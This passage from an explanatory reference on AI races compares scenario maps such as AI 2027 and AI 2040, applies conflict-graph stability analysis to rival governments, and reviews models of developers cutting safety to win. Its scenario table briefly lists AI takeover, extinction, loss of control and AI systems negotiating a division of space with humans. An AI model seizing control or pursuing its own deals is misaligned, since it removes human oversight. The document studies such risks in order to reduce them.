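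The group prefers this to a complete halt, which it thinks could plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. Its own plan could collapse too, so each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement fails, each country is supposed to destroy its own chips before the other takes them, so that the race resumes with less computing power. If they failed to destroy the chips, the race would resume with more computing power than if they had never built the data centres.

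*AI 2040* assumes that the US government acts in the best interests of its own country and the world, and that China behaves as it realistically would. It can therefore show that a path exists, but not how likely the US government is to take it.

### The maps compared

| Map | Actors | Branching decision | Can the world leave the race? | End states | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 chart | United States, China, AI populations | China backs down, steals or attacks | Yes, through joint control or if one country gives up | Successful alignment, AI takeover, ruinous war | None |
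| *AI 2027* | One leading US developer, both governments, AI systems | A committee slows down or carries on | In the slowdown ending, through a treaty that AI systems negotiate | Extinction; US-led world government | For dates, not for the endings |
| AI Futures Project on competing AIs | Three US developers, many governments, AI systems | The US shuts Agent-4 down; AI systems choose a deal over war | Yes, through a similar treaty | Space divided between humans and AI systems | None for the branches |
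| 2025 model without cooperation | Superpowers, middle powers | The country behind attacks or waits | Only by reaching an end state | Dominance, loss of control, major war | In words |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Governments, developers | Governments leave companies alone, take over, threaten sabotage or agree to halt | Yes, through a halt | Left open after a halt | Risk ratings in words |
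| AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* | United States, China, developers | Both governments agree to slow down | Yes, but the race can restart | Safe superintelligence, or a new race if the deal fails | In words |

The maps disagree most about whether the world can leave a race, mainly because they start from different assumptions. The 2025 model excludes cooperation, so it has no cooperative way out, whereas *AI 2040* was written to describe one. The number of maps with an exit is therefore weak evidence about the chance of finding one, especially as three of the six come from the same small group of people.

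### Does describing a race help to cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. People who believe they are in a race are more likely to see other countries as opponents and to think that caution will make them lose. *AI 2027* illustrates this danger when OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause because they think pausing could give China control of the future. The scenario is explicitly not a recommendation, but a government could still read it as a reason to speed up.

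The usual reply is that the incentives exist whatever anyone calls them. In July, Fortune (2026) cited experts who said that no AI company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would gain ground. Later delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that some restraint is possible without an agreement, but those delays are much shorter than the decade in *AI 2040*.

How much talk of a race matters depends on what governments want. With the ranking used earlier for Leader and Rival, each government prefers to race whatever it expects the other to do, so such talk makes little difference. But if each likes mutual restraint best and would race only for fear of being left behind, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, and each government's choice depends on what it expects from the other. If both then believe a map in which the rival always races, both will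 race, even though they would prefer mutual restraint.

Refusing to map the race would not remove that fear, and it would make routes out of the race harder to find. A better precaution is to include those routes even when they look unlikely. Analysts who leave out cooperation, as the 2025 model does, should say so beside the end states. Otherwise, a government that sees only domination, disaster and war may decide that it has to win.

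## How can a graph show where rival governments would stop?

An analyst can rank the possible states of a conflict as each government would, and work out from the rankings where the governments would stop, whereas scenario writers decide for themselves what each government does next. The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution is a well-developed method for this. Hipel, Fang and Kilgour (2019), in *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, trace it to a research group at the University of Waterloo in Canada, which began work in the 1980s on disputes over water and pollution. Analysts have since used it to study many other conflicts, including how India and Pakistan might demilitarise a glacier.

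Nobody appears to have published an application to an AI race. The analysis of Leader and Rival below is therefore this reference's own.

### Options, states and rankings

The analyst first lists the actors and their options, which each actor can take or not take. Leader and Rival each have one option, to race. As in morphological analysis, every combination of choices is a candidate state until the analyst rules it out as impossible. *Studying Economic Sanctions using the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Sabtan, 2018) gives signing a peace treaty while attacking as an example of an impossible combination. But a government could do both, just as it could race secretly under a binding agreement.

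Combinations can also share a node if the differences between them no longer matter. In a pollution dispute in Elmira, Ontario, a chemical company could abandon its plant for good. Kato (2022), in *State Definition for Conflict Analysis with Four-valued Logic*, notes that the usual model treats abandonment as a single state, whatever the environment ministry and the local government choose. Catastrophe is a single node in the Leader and Rival graph for the same reason.

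Each actor then gets its own directed graph, with all the states but only the arrows it controls. Laying Leader's graph over Rival's gives a combined graph like the one described earlier.

Finally, the analyst ranks the states by each actor's preferences. The method doesn't require numbers for how much better one state is than another, which is an advantage here because nobody can say how many times worse a mutual race is than mutual restraint.

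Hipel and colleagues describe a quick way to produce a ranking from a short list of priorities. Suppose Leader cares most that Rival does not race, and next that Leader itself does. With two priorities, a state scores 2 if it meets the more important one and 1 if it meets the other:

| State | Rival does not race | Leader races | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader races alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mutual restraint | 2 | 0 | 2 |
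| Mutual race | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma ranking used earlier. With more priorities, the weights continue as 4, 8 and so on, so that each priority outweighs all the lesser ones combined.

### Four rules for stopping

The rules for predicting where actors stop are older than the graphs. In the 1960s Nigel Howard developed metagame analysis, a version of game theory without numerical payoffs, and researchers first used it on problems such as the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons. Howard thought Nash's rule missed something in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation isn't stable under that rule, even though both sides would prefer it to mutual defection.

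Howard's solution was to imagine the game that would exist if one player chose last, knowing the others' choices. Players who think this way consider how an opponent could answer each move. Howard derived two new rules from this idea in his 1971 book, general metarationality and symmetric metarationality. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel added sequential stability in 1979, and the first major paper to put the rules on a graph appeared in 1987.

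All four rules are defined using unilateral improvements, which are moves that an actor can make alone to a state it prefers. For an actor i in a state s, let R<sub>i</sub>(s) be the set of states that i can reach in one move, and R<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>(s) the subset that i prefers to s. The other actor is j.

| Rule | State s is stable for i if | What i considers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | R<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>(s) is empty | Its own next move |
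| General metarationality | for every s<sub>1</sub> in R<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>(s), some s<sub>2</sub> in R<sub>j</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) is no better for i than s | Any reply j could make |
| Symmetric metarationality | the same holds, and no s<sub>3</sub> in R<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) is better for i than s either | Any reply j could make, and i's own next move after it |
| Sequential stability | for every s<sub>1</sub> in R<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>(s), some s<sub>2</sub> in R<sub>j</sub><sup>+</sup>(s<sub>1</sub>) is no better for i than s | Replies j would want to make |

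An actor following Nash's rule stops only when it has no move that would leave it better off. Under general metarationality, it also stops if the other actor could respond to every such move in a way that leaves it no better off than before. Symmetric metarationality adds the condition that the first actor can't escape the response with another move. Sequential stability instead counts a response only if it benefits the actor who makes it.

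A state is an equilibrium under a rule if it is stable for every actor. With more than two actors, the reply can be a series of moves by the others, as long as no actor moves twice in a row.

Any state that passes Nash's rule also passes the other three, because no actor can improve its position by moving alone, so rivals have no improvement to answer. Any state that passes symmetric metarationality or sequential stability also passes general metarationality, which accepts the widest range of replies. Hipel and colleagues report that sequential stability always yields at least one equilibrium if preferences and moves are transitive. Moves are transitive if an actor that can go from one state to a second, and then to a third, can also go directly to the third.

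### Leader and Rival under the four rules

We leave out the two end states and the thief for now. The mutual race is a Nash equilibrium, as shown earlier, so it satisfies all four rules.

Mutual restraint fails Nash's rule because Leader would gain by racing alone. It passes general metarationality because Rival can respond by racing too, and Leader likes a mutual race less than mutual restraint. It passes symmetric metarationality because Leader's only move from the mutual race is to slow down while Rival races, which Leader likes even less. It also passes sequential stability because Rival prefers the mutual race to being left behind, so it would want to respond this way. The same reasoning holds with the governments swapped.

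| State | Nash | General metarationality | Symmetric metarationality | Sequential stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader races alone | No | No | No | No |
| Rival races alone | No | No | No | No |
| Mutual race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hipel and colleagues reach the same conclusions for the United States and China in an example about greenhouse gases, because they give the two countries the same rankings. Lasting restraint therefore depends on governments looking at least one reply ahead. It also depends on verification, because the other government must notice a defection in time to reply.

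We can now restore the arrows by which either government can attack and cause a catastrophe, assuming that both rank catastrophe last. If Rival is racing alone and Leader considers joining in, Rival could respond by attacking, which would leave Leader worse off than before. Under general and symmetric metarationality, this possibility is enough to stop Leader, even though Rival would be bringing about its own worst outcome. The same argument works with the roles reversed, and all four states become equilibria under both rules. These two rules are therefore of little use in a graph where anyone can start a catastrophe from almost any state. Under sequential stability, the equilibria are the same as before, because neither government would want to attack.

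Greater fear of a mutual race can make restraint less stable. Suppose, again leaving out attacks, that both governments fear a mutual race so much that they would rather fall behind. Game theorists call this ranking chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If Leader defects from mutual restraint, Rival could respond by racing but would not want to. Restraint is therefore stable under general and symmetric metarationality but not under sequential stability, because neither government believes that the other would respond.

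### Moves that the rival cannot answer

So far, Rival could always respond to a defection. Suppose instead that Leader's first defection leads immediately to a new end state in which Leader dominates and Rival has no moves, and that Leader prefers this state to mutual restraint. Mutual restraint was already unstable under Nash's rule. Under the other three rules, it is stable only if Rival has a reply that leaves Leader no better off than before defecting, and Rival now has no reply. Mutual restraint is therefore unstable under all four rules, even though both governments rank the original four states as before.

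It would not help if Rival could still answer Leader's other moves, because every improvement needs an answer. Kato proves this with a small abstract graph. A state passes all three rules that consider replies, then fails them all when the actor gains an extra improvement that nobody can answer.

A first move endangers restraint by removing the rival's reply, which an irreversible move doesn't always do. Hipel and colleagues draw a version of their climate example in which a country that stops cutting emissions can't start again. If racing were irreversible in the same way, Rival could still answer Leader's defection by racing, so restraint would pass the same three rules as before. But the mutual race would become permanent, because neither government could slow down.

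Kato (2026) proves a more general result in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*. Giving an actor's rivals more moves can only add to the set of states where the actor is content to stay, and taking moves away from them can only shrink that set. The effect is reversed for the actor's own moves, so giving it more of them can only shrink the set.

Export controls on AI chips have both effects. If they made it impossible for Rival to race, mutual restraint would be stable for Rival under every rule, because Rival could not leave it. But it would not be stable for Leader, which could race without provoking a reply, and the world would settle in "Leader races alone". Some supporters of export controls would welcome that outcome because they expect Leader to use its safe lead to develop AI carefully, but Rival could not make Leader do so. Actual controls slow a rival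 down without stopping it, so Rival can still reply, but later.

The assumption that dominance follows at once is also strong. A government would probably have to race alone for months or years before becoming dominant, and its rival could respond during that time. If Leader needs six months to become dominant and Rival needs twelve to catch up, the response comes too late to deter Leader, and the analyst should not count it. The standard graph does not represent time, so it cannot show whether a response would come soon enough. *A New Time-Sensitive Graph Model for Conflict Resolution with Simultaneous Decision-Maker Moves* (2025) adds time to the method and lets actors move simultaneously.

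Leader might prefer mutual restraint to trying for dominance if it thought the attempt would probably end in losing control of its own AI. The new arrow would then not be an improvement for Leader, and restraint would again pass three of the four rules.

### Beliefs about what a rival can do

A reply deters Leader only if Leader believes Rival could make it. Kato therefore adds actions, such as announcements, military exercises and leaks, that change what governments believe without changing the state. The standard method treats these actions as having no effect.

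Evidence that a rival could respond to a government's move can add states where that government is willing to stay, but never remove any. Evidence that the rival couldn't respond has the opposite effect. Suppose Rival releases an AI model nearly as good as Leader's. Leader learns that racing alone would not keep it ahead for long, which supports restraint. A leak showing that Rival is short of chips would weaken the case for restraint. False evidence has the same effects as true evidence, so a bluff can work too.

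Evidence about a government's own abilities has the opposite effect. If Leader learns that it could build much better AI than it had thought, it sees more ways to improve its position and has more reason to leave mutual restraint.

Conflicting evidence can leave a belief stuck. If Leader treats a threat as real whenever there is some evidence for it, a later leak can't change its mind. If Leader instead dismisses a threat whenever there is some evidence against it, no later display of strength will make the threat credible again. This result assumes that evidence only accumulates. Intelligence agencies sometimes discredit a source and change their assessments, so real beliefs are less rigid than the model's.

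Kato separates what rivals could do from what they would want to do. Beliefs about a rival's intentions affect only sequential stability, because the other rules don't depend on whether a reply is in the rival's interest. In 1995, for example, two groups of electronics companies had incompatible formats for what became the DVD, and a group of computer companies put pressure on both. The computer companies could have responded against either side throughout the negotiations, so general metarationality gives the same result at every stage. Only sequential stability can distinguish the stages, because it depends on whether the computer companies would have responded.

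Kato also gives an example with two powers and a third party that could side with either. In an AI race, the third party might be a country that supplies both powers with equipment for making chips. The third party would prefer to stay neutral, but neither power knows this. If both powers take its mixed signals as a serious threat, each fears that an aggressive move would push it towards the other, and both leave things as they are. If they dismiss the signals, neither is deterred from making such a move.

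### Leaving the mutual race together

In the original graph, the mutual race and mutual restraint are both equilibria under sequential stability, and both governments prefer mutual restraint to the race. But neither will slow down first, and even if Leader did, Rival would have to give up its best state to reach mutual restraint.

Coalition analysis allows actors to move together if every member ends up better off. Leader and Rival can then go from the mutual race to mutual restraint in one coordinated step, called an equilibrium jump. The mutual race is stable against each government acting alone but not against the two acting together. Once both are in mutual restraint, the reply each government expects from the other again deters it from racing.

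If Leader could move straight to dominance, however, an agreement to stop racing would not last, because Leader would prefer dominance and Rival couldn't answer the move. The agreement would also have to remove Leader's option to make that move.

A joint plan is also no more secure than its weakest step, as Kato proves for a version of the method that grades each move by the evidence for it. For example, if evidence conflicts about whether Rival's government could make its developers slow down, the whole plan is equally doubtful.

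Stability analysis shows only whether actors would stay in a state once they reached it. To find out whether they could reach it from today's state, analysts use status quo analysis, which traces the possible paths. They choose which kinds of moves to allow, such as any move, only improvements, or joint improvements as well.

| Starting state | States reachable if each government makes only its own improvements |
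|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | Leader races alone, Rival races alone, mutual race |
| Leader races alone | Mutual race |
| Rival races alone | Mutual race |
| Mutual race | None |

No path of this kind leads into mutual restraint. Two governments that look ahead can stay in mutual restraint if they start there, but from anywhere else they can reach it only by coordinating or accepting a temporary loss. The United States and China had not agreed to slow down by early December 2026. If their situation counts as a mutual race with these rankings, the stability of restraint matters only after an agreement.

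### Contradictory intelligence

Governments often have to decide with incomplete or contradictory intelligence. Kato's four-valued version of the method, published in September 2026, records one of four things about each option: evidence that the actor can take it, evidence that it can't, both, or neither. The analyst then chooses whether to count "both" as a yes or a no, and does the same for "neither". This gives four ways of reading the evidence, from the most cautious about accepting that an option is possible to the most accepting. A result that holds under all four doesn't depend on how the analyst treats contradictory or missing evidence.

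Kato applies this to the earlier escalation example, in which nation B would most like to escalate alone. This time, the intelligence about whether B can do so is contradictory.

If the analyst counts the contradictory evidence as a no, B cannot escalate, and mutual de-escalation passes even Nash's rule. If the analyst counts it as a yes, B can improve its position by escalating, so mutual de-escalation fails Nash's rule. But A would respond by escalating too, and B prefers mutual de-escalation to mutual escalation. Mutual de-escalation therefore passes the other three rules under either reading. The endless cycle described earlier happens only if B doesn't consider A's response before escalating.

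Kato also tries to rule out catastrophe by having the analyst remove the nuclear exchange from the graph, together with every state one move away from it. If all actors stay within the remaining states, they can't reach the exchange, because any path to it must first pass through a state one move away.

In this example, the only such state is mutual escalation, which is also the threat that deters B. If the analyst removes it to make the graph safer, A can no longer answer an escalation, so B loses its reason to hold back. De-escalation then fails every rule if the analyst counts the evidence about B as a yes.

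For Leader and Rival, however, the analyst has to remove all three states with racing, because either government can cause a catastrophe from any of them. This leaves only mutual restraint and safe settlement. Restraint then passes every rule, but only because the analyst has assumed that nobody will race.

Kato has checked much of the mathematics in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The checked results include the relations between the four rules, such as that every Nash-stable state passes the other three. The checking also exposed a mistake in Kato's requirement that more evidence should never reverse an analyst's decision to accept a possibility. Three of the four ways of reading evidence break this requirement, so Kato replaced it. A cautious analyst may reasonably withdraw acceptance when contradictory evidence arrives. The theorem about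 avoiding catastrophe has a proof on paper but not yet in Lean.

### Unknown rankings and too many states

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a ranking, but not that a government has that ranking. Hipel and colleagues call finding the preferences the most important step in building such a model, and often the hardest. Sabtan shows how much can depend on the preferences in a study of the 2014 conflict between OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and American shale oil producers. The study uses the same graph with two different rankings, one for financial pressure that the shale producers could tolerate and one for pressure that they couldn't. The outcome surprised OPEC, perhaps because it had misjudged how much pressure it was applying.

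A government that cuts off a rival's chips could make the same mistake. The problem is worse for AI because no government has experienced the states it is ranking, and officials within one government may rank them differently. Researchers have extended the method to rankings that are partly unknown, vague or known only as probabilities, but someone must still specify which comparisons are uncertain.

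An analyst can also work backwards, choosing a state and finding which preference rankings would make it an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is stable under Nash's rule only if neither government prefers racing alone. The weaker test of sequential stability allows a government to prefer racing alone, provided that its rival would rather join the race than fall behind and that the government itself doesn't prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Checking these conditions takes less information than establishing a full ranking. But as Sabtan points out, the calculation doesn't show how to get a government to hold the required preferences.

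The graph also grows quickly, because each new yes-or-no option doubles the number of candidate states. Suppose Leader and Rival can each race, cut off the other's supplies and attack. These six options give 64 combinations. If three developers can each release a model and one criminal group can steal one, the total rises to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Even if a list of priorities produces the rankings, someone has to check that each actor's ranking is believable.

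Sabtan suggests a shortcut for large conflicts. The analyst picks a trigger, the first option that anyone uses and the one that forces a response, and keeps only the states in which someone has used it. This can halve the graph. In the example of Leader and Rival, if the trigger is Leader's decision to race, the remaining states are "Leader races alone" and the mutual race. Those states are enough to study how Rival would respond, but not whether mutual restraint would last, because the shortcut removes mutual restraint from the graph.

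## When do AI developers choose speed over safety?

The graph of Leader and Rival has one actor per country. An analyst can add the developers' own decisions by letting each developer move between careful and hasty development. A graph of two developers then has the same four-state layout as a graph of two governments. In several models, the developers' rankings of those states follow from the size of the prize, the number of competitors and the chance of disaster.

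### A race between two teams

Much of this work starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

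A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. If both choose total safety, the stronger team wins and the weaker one gets 0.5. But the weaker team could win, and get almost 0.9, by cutting its safety to just below 0.9. The stronger team can then retake the lead by reducing its safety slightly, the weaker team cuts again, and so on.

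The teams stop cutting safety when the stronger team's safety has fallen to 0.2. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, and winning would then be worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking. The stronger team wins, as it would have if neither team had cut safety, but the chance of disaster is now 80%.

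The same reasoning works for any lead Δ. Overtaking a team with safety s is worth just under s − Δ, and conceding is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the winner's safety level in equilibrium is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 or more allows total safety.

### More rivals, more enmity, more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than skimping on safety, and the risk is lower. The table applies their formulas to μ = 1.5.

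| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity raises the risk in every column because it makes conceding less attractive. When no team knows any team's capability, adding teams also reduces safety, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to keep its own AI safe. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), which is 0.75 for two teams with enmity of 1 and 0.3 for five.

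More teams can also make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in this model because the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, lets luck affect the result too. Teams that discover they are close still cut corners, but teams that discover they are far apart compete less. As luck becomes more important, the reduction in competition outweighs the corner-cutting, and a race in which every team knows all the capabilities becomes safer than one in which each team knows only its own. Some luck seems more realistic than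 none because AI research is uncertain.

Developers could reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models such an agreement as a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and every team values the donations as highly as its own profits, effective enmity halves. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the winner's safety would double to 0.4. However, the winner might be powerful enough to ignore the courts and break its promise.

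### Racing at an expected loss

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster counts as 0, so winning the race never has a negative payoff. A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), allows AGI to have a negative expected value for the firm that builds it. In this model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

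If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of those resources on speed, because each firm keeps the whole benefit of improving its chance of winning, while the extra danger falls on everyone.

An example, with numbers that are not from their paper, shows why a firm might race at an expected loss. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, worth −1 to every firm, and a 40% chance of success, worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others. The expected value of winning is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and that of losing is −0.6. A firm without competitors would not build AGI, since not building it is worth 0, but a firm that expects somebody else to build it would race, since −0.2 is better than −0.6.

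A firm that drops out of the AI race is still exposed to a catastrophe, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The article suggests that this could be why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions. A rule that binds every firm would let them all avoid a race they don't want to run.

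Firms race at an expected loss only when their number exceeds a critical threshold. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below that threshold they also make it safer, because firms spend some of those resources on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though that would also concentrate power in fewer companies.

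Competition can also slow developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay its release to learn from a rival's. This is a good reason to wait if the likely failure is a costly product recall, but not if the rival's failure would destroy both firms.

### The hazard that each developer ignores

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster developers go when they race. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and keeps that share constant throughout. A catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out the future profits of all three. Arriving early improves a developer's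 chance of winning a commercial prize.

Delay reduces the danger because it gives safety research more time. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the takeoff period) if all three developers take one month longer. A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. If only one developer takes the extra month, the hazard falls by V/3. All three are safer, but the developer that slowed down counts only the benefit to itself.

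A developer that delays by a month on its own bears the whole loss, which is 0.25% from receiving its profits later and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so the value of the delay, V, must be at least 8.25%. If a common rule delays all three developers by a month, nobody's odds change, and the rule is worthwhile for them as a group whenever V is at least 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the value needed for one developer to delay alone.

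With N developers, the racing threshold is V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers choose separately, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
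| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the hazard that their own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of that gap. The two causes multiply each other, so each one's share depends on which is removed first. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

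In Gan's model, more developers increase the risk even though each newcomer brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed amount among the developers. In the table, the total hazard at any given research share stays the same as developers join. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

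### How much the 69 months depends on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, the three companies and a 40% risk under stricter safety rules. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, and chose κ to match those shares. With that value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. From these inputs, the model calculates that a common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months.

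That result depends heavily on how dangerous full speed is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule allows 0.72% of computing power for capability research, and the takeoff lasts about 48 months by Gan's formula. The rule then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months.

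The calibration fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because no value of κ then makes developers choose the 50% share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5–10%, which are below that limit. Gan replies that the risk in the model should be higher than these estimates because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff and the surveys don't. When the calibration fails, developers would still race, but the model couldn't explain the assumed speed.

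The model also relies on safety research being effective. In the baseline, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. If the research achieved nothing, going slower would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow developers down.

In the model, developers' computing power doubles every six months regardless of how they use it. After 69 months they have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so 0.06% of it is more than their entire initial supply. Companies probably would not keep buying chips at that rate while using almost none of them for research.

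Gan's tests consistently show that developers race faster than a common rule would allow, and that extra safety work alone reduces risk less than one might expect. If every developer devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the race speeds up and the risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

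### What can one developer achieve by slowing down?

If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the restrained developer no longer adding much danger, since the risk would still fall to about 61% if the other two did not react.

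With three developers, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer has without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, it is worth exactly three times as much.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed can lead its competitors to slow down too, leaving all of them better off. *Racing to the Precipice* does not study commitments, but its payoffs imply something similar. If the stronger team, with capability 0.9, binds itself to total safety, the weaker team can win with safety just below 0.9. The risk of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%, and the stronger team's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45 even though it loses. The commitment has to be binding, because once the weaker team has chosen its safety level, the stronger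 one could win by lowering its own very slightly.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), one firm can end the race by stopping. Two firms develop at full speed until they stop permanently, and each sees at once when the other stops. Developing the technology is dangerous, but using existing technology is not. Once one firm has stopped, the other compares the profit from further development with the danger. If another month would raise its profits by 1% and bring a 2% chance of disaster, it stops too. Each firm can predict this, so neither goes past the point where the danger outweighs the profit. Before that point, stopping alone achieves much less, because the other firm carries on.

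Three assumptions separate this result from Gan's. Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't pause in response to a rival's pause. Each of them also adds to the danger, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* only the most advanced firm does. Finally, stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin*, so a firm that has stopped can't overtake its rivals later, which gives them one less reason to keep going.

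Actual pauses, such as Anthropic's delay, are temporary and not fully visible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) matches them more closely by letting firms change speed at any time. In its model, safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that research.

Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research advances half as fast as racing firms do. If the firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by only 5% a year, so they do better by racing unless it brings a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. If firms consider only their current positions, they race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate risk, either choice can be an equilibrium, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to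 do. Public calls to slow down, such as those some developers made in 2026, could matter most in this middle range.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that people respond to restraint with restraint. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 338 people played a race in pairs, choosing between safe development and faster but riskier development. They were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so, but raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a danger they share.

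### When does openness help?

The models reach opposite conclusions about openness partly because they make different things public.

| What becomes public | Effect | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Each team's capability | More risk in most cases, according to Armstrong and colleagues | The highest score always wins |
| Each team's capability | Often less risk than when teams know only their own, according to Emery and colleagues | Luck also affects who wins |
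| Every research finding that improves capability | Developers slow to the pace of a common rule, according to Gan | Findings reach all developers immediately |
| A firm's decision to stop | Rivals can stop too, according to *Racing to Ruin* | Stopping is permanent |
| Capabilities that a firm has not yet deployed | Restraint is easier to sustain, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A rival can reply only to what it sees |

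Gan's result holds because all developers share one frontier, so none can get ahead and there is no contest between them. One developer's research moves the frontier a third as far as the same effort by all three. This reduces the benefit of arriving sooner and the added hazard in the same proportion, so each developer makes the same trade-off between them as it would under a common rule.

Sharing findings also puts developers level with one another, which is the worst case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When two teams know that they are equal, the lead Δ is zero, safety falls to zero, and disaster is certain. But a team in that model can still get ahead by dropping a precaution, whereas in Gan's model haste gives no advantage because everyone gets the results.

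Real publication would be slower and less complete. Gan notes that any delay in publishing brings back part of the contest, that research kept private gives developers a reason to speed up again, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish. Partial openness could therefore be worse than secrecy if it lets developers catch up with each other but still lets each of them pull ahead. Gan leaves out the danger that criminals or terrorists might use published findings.

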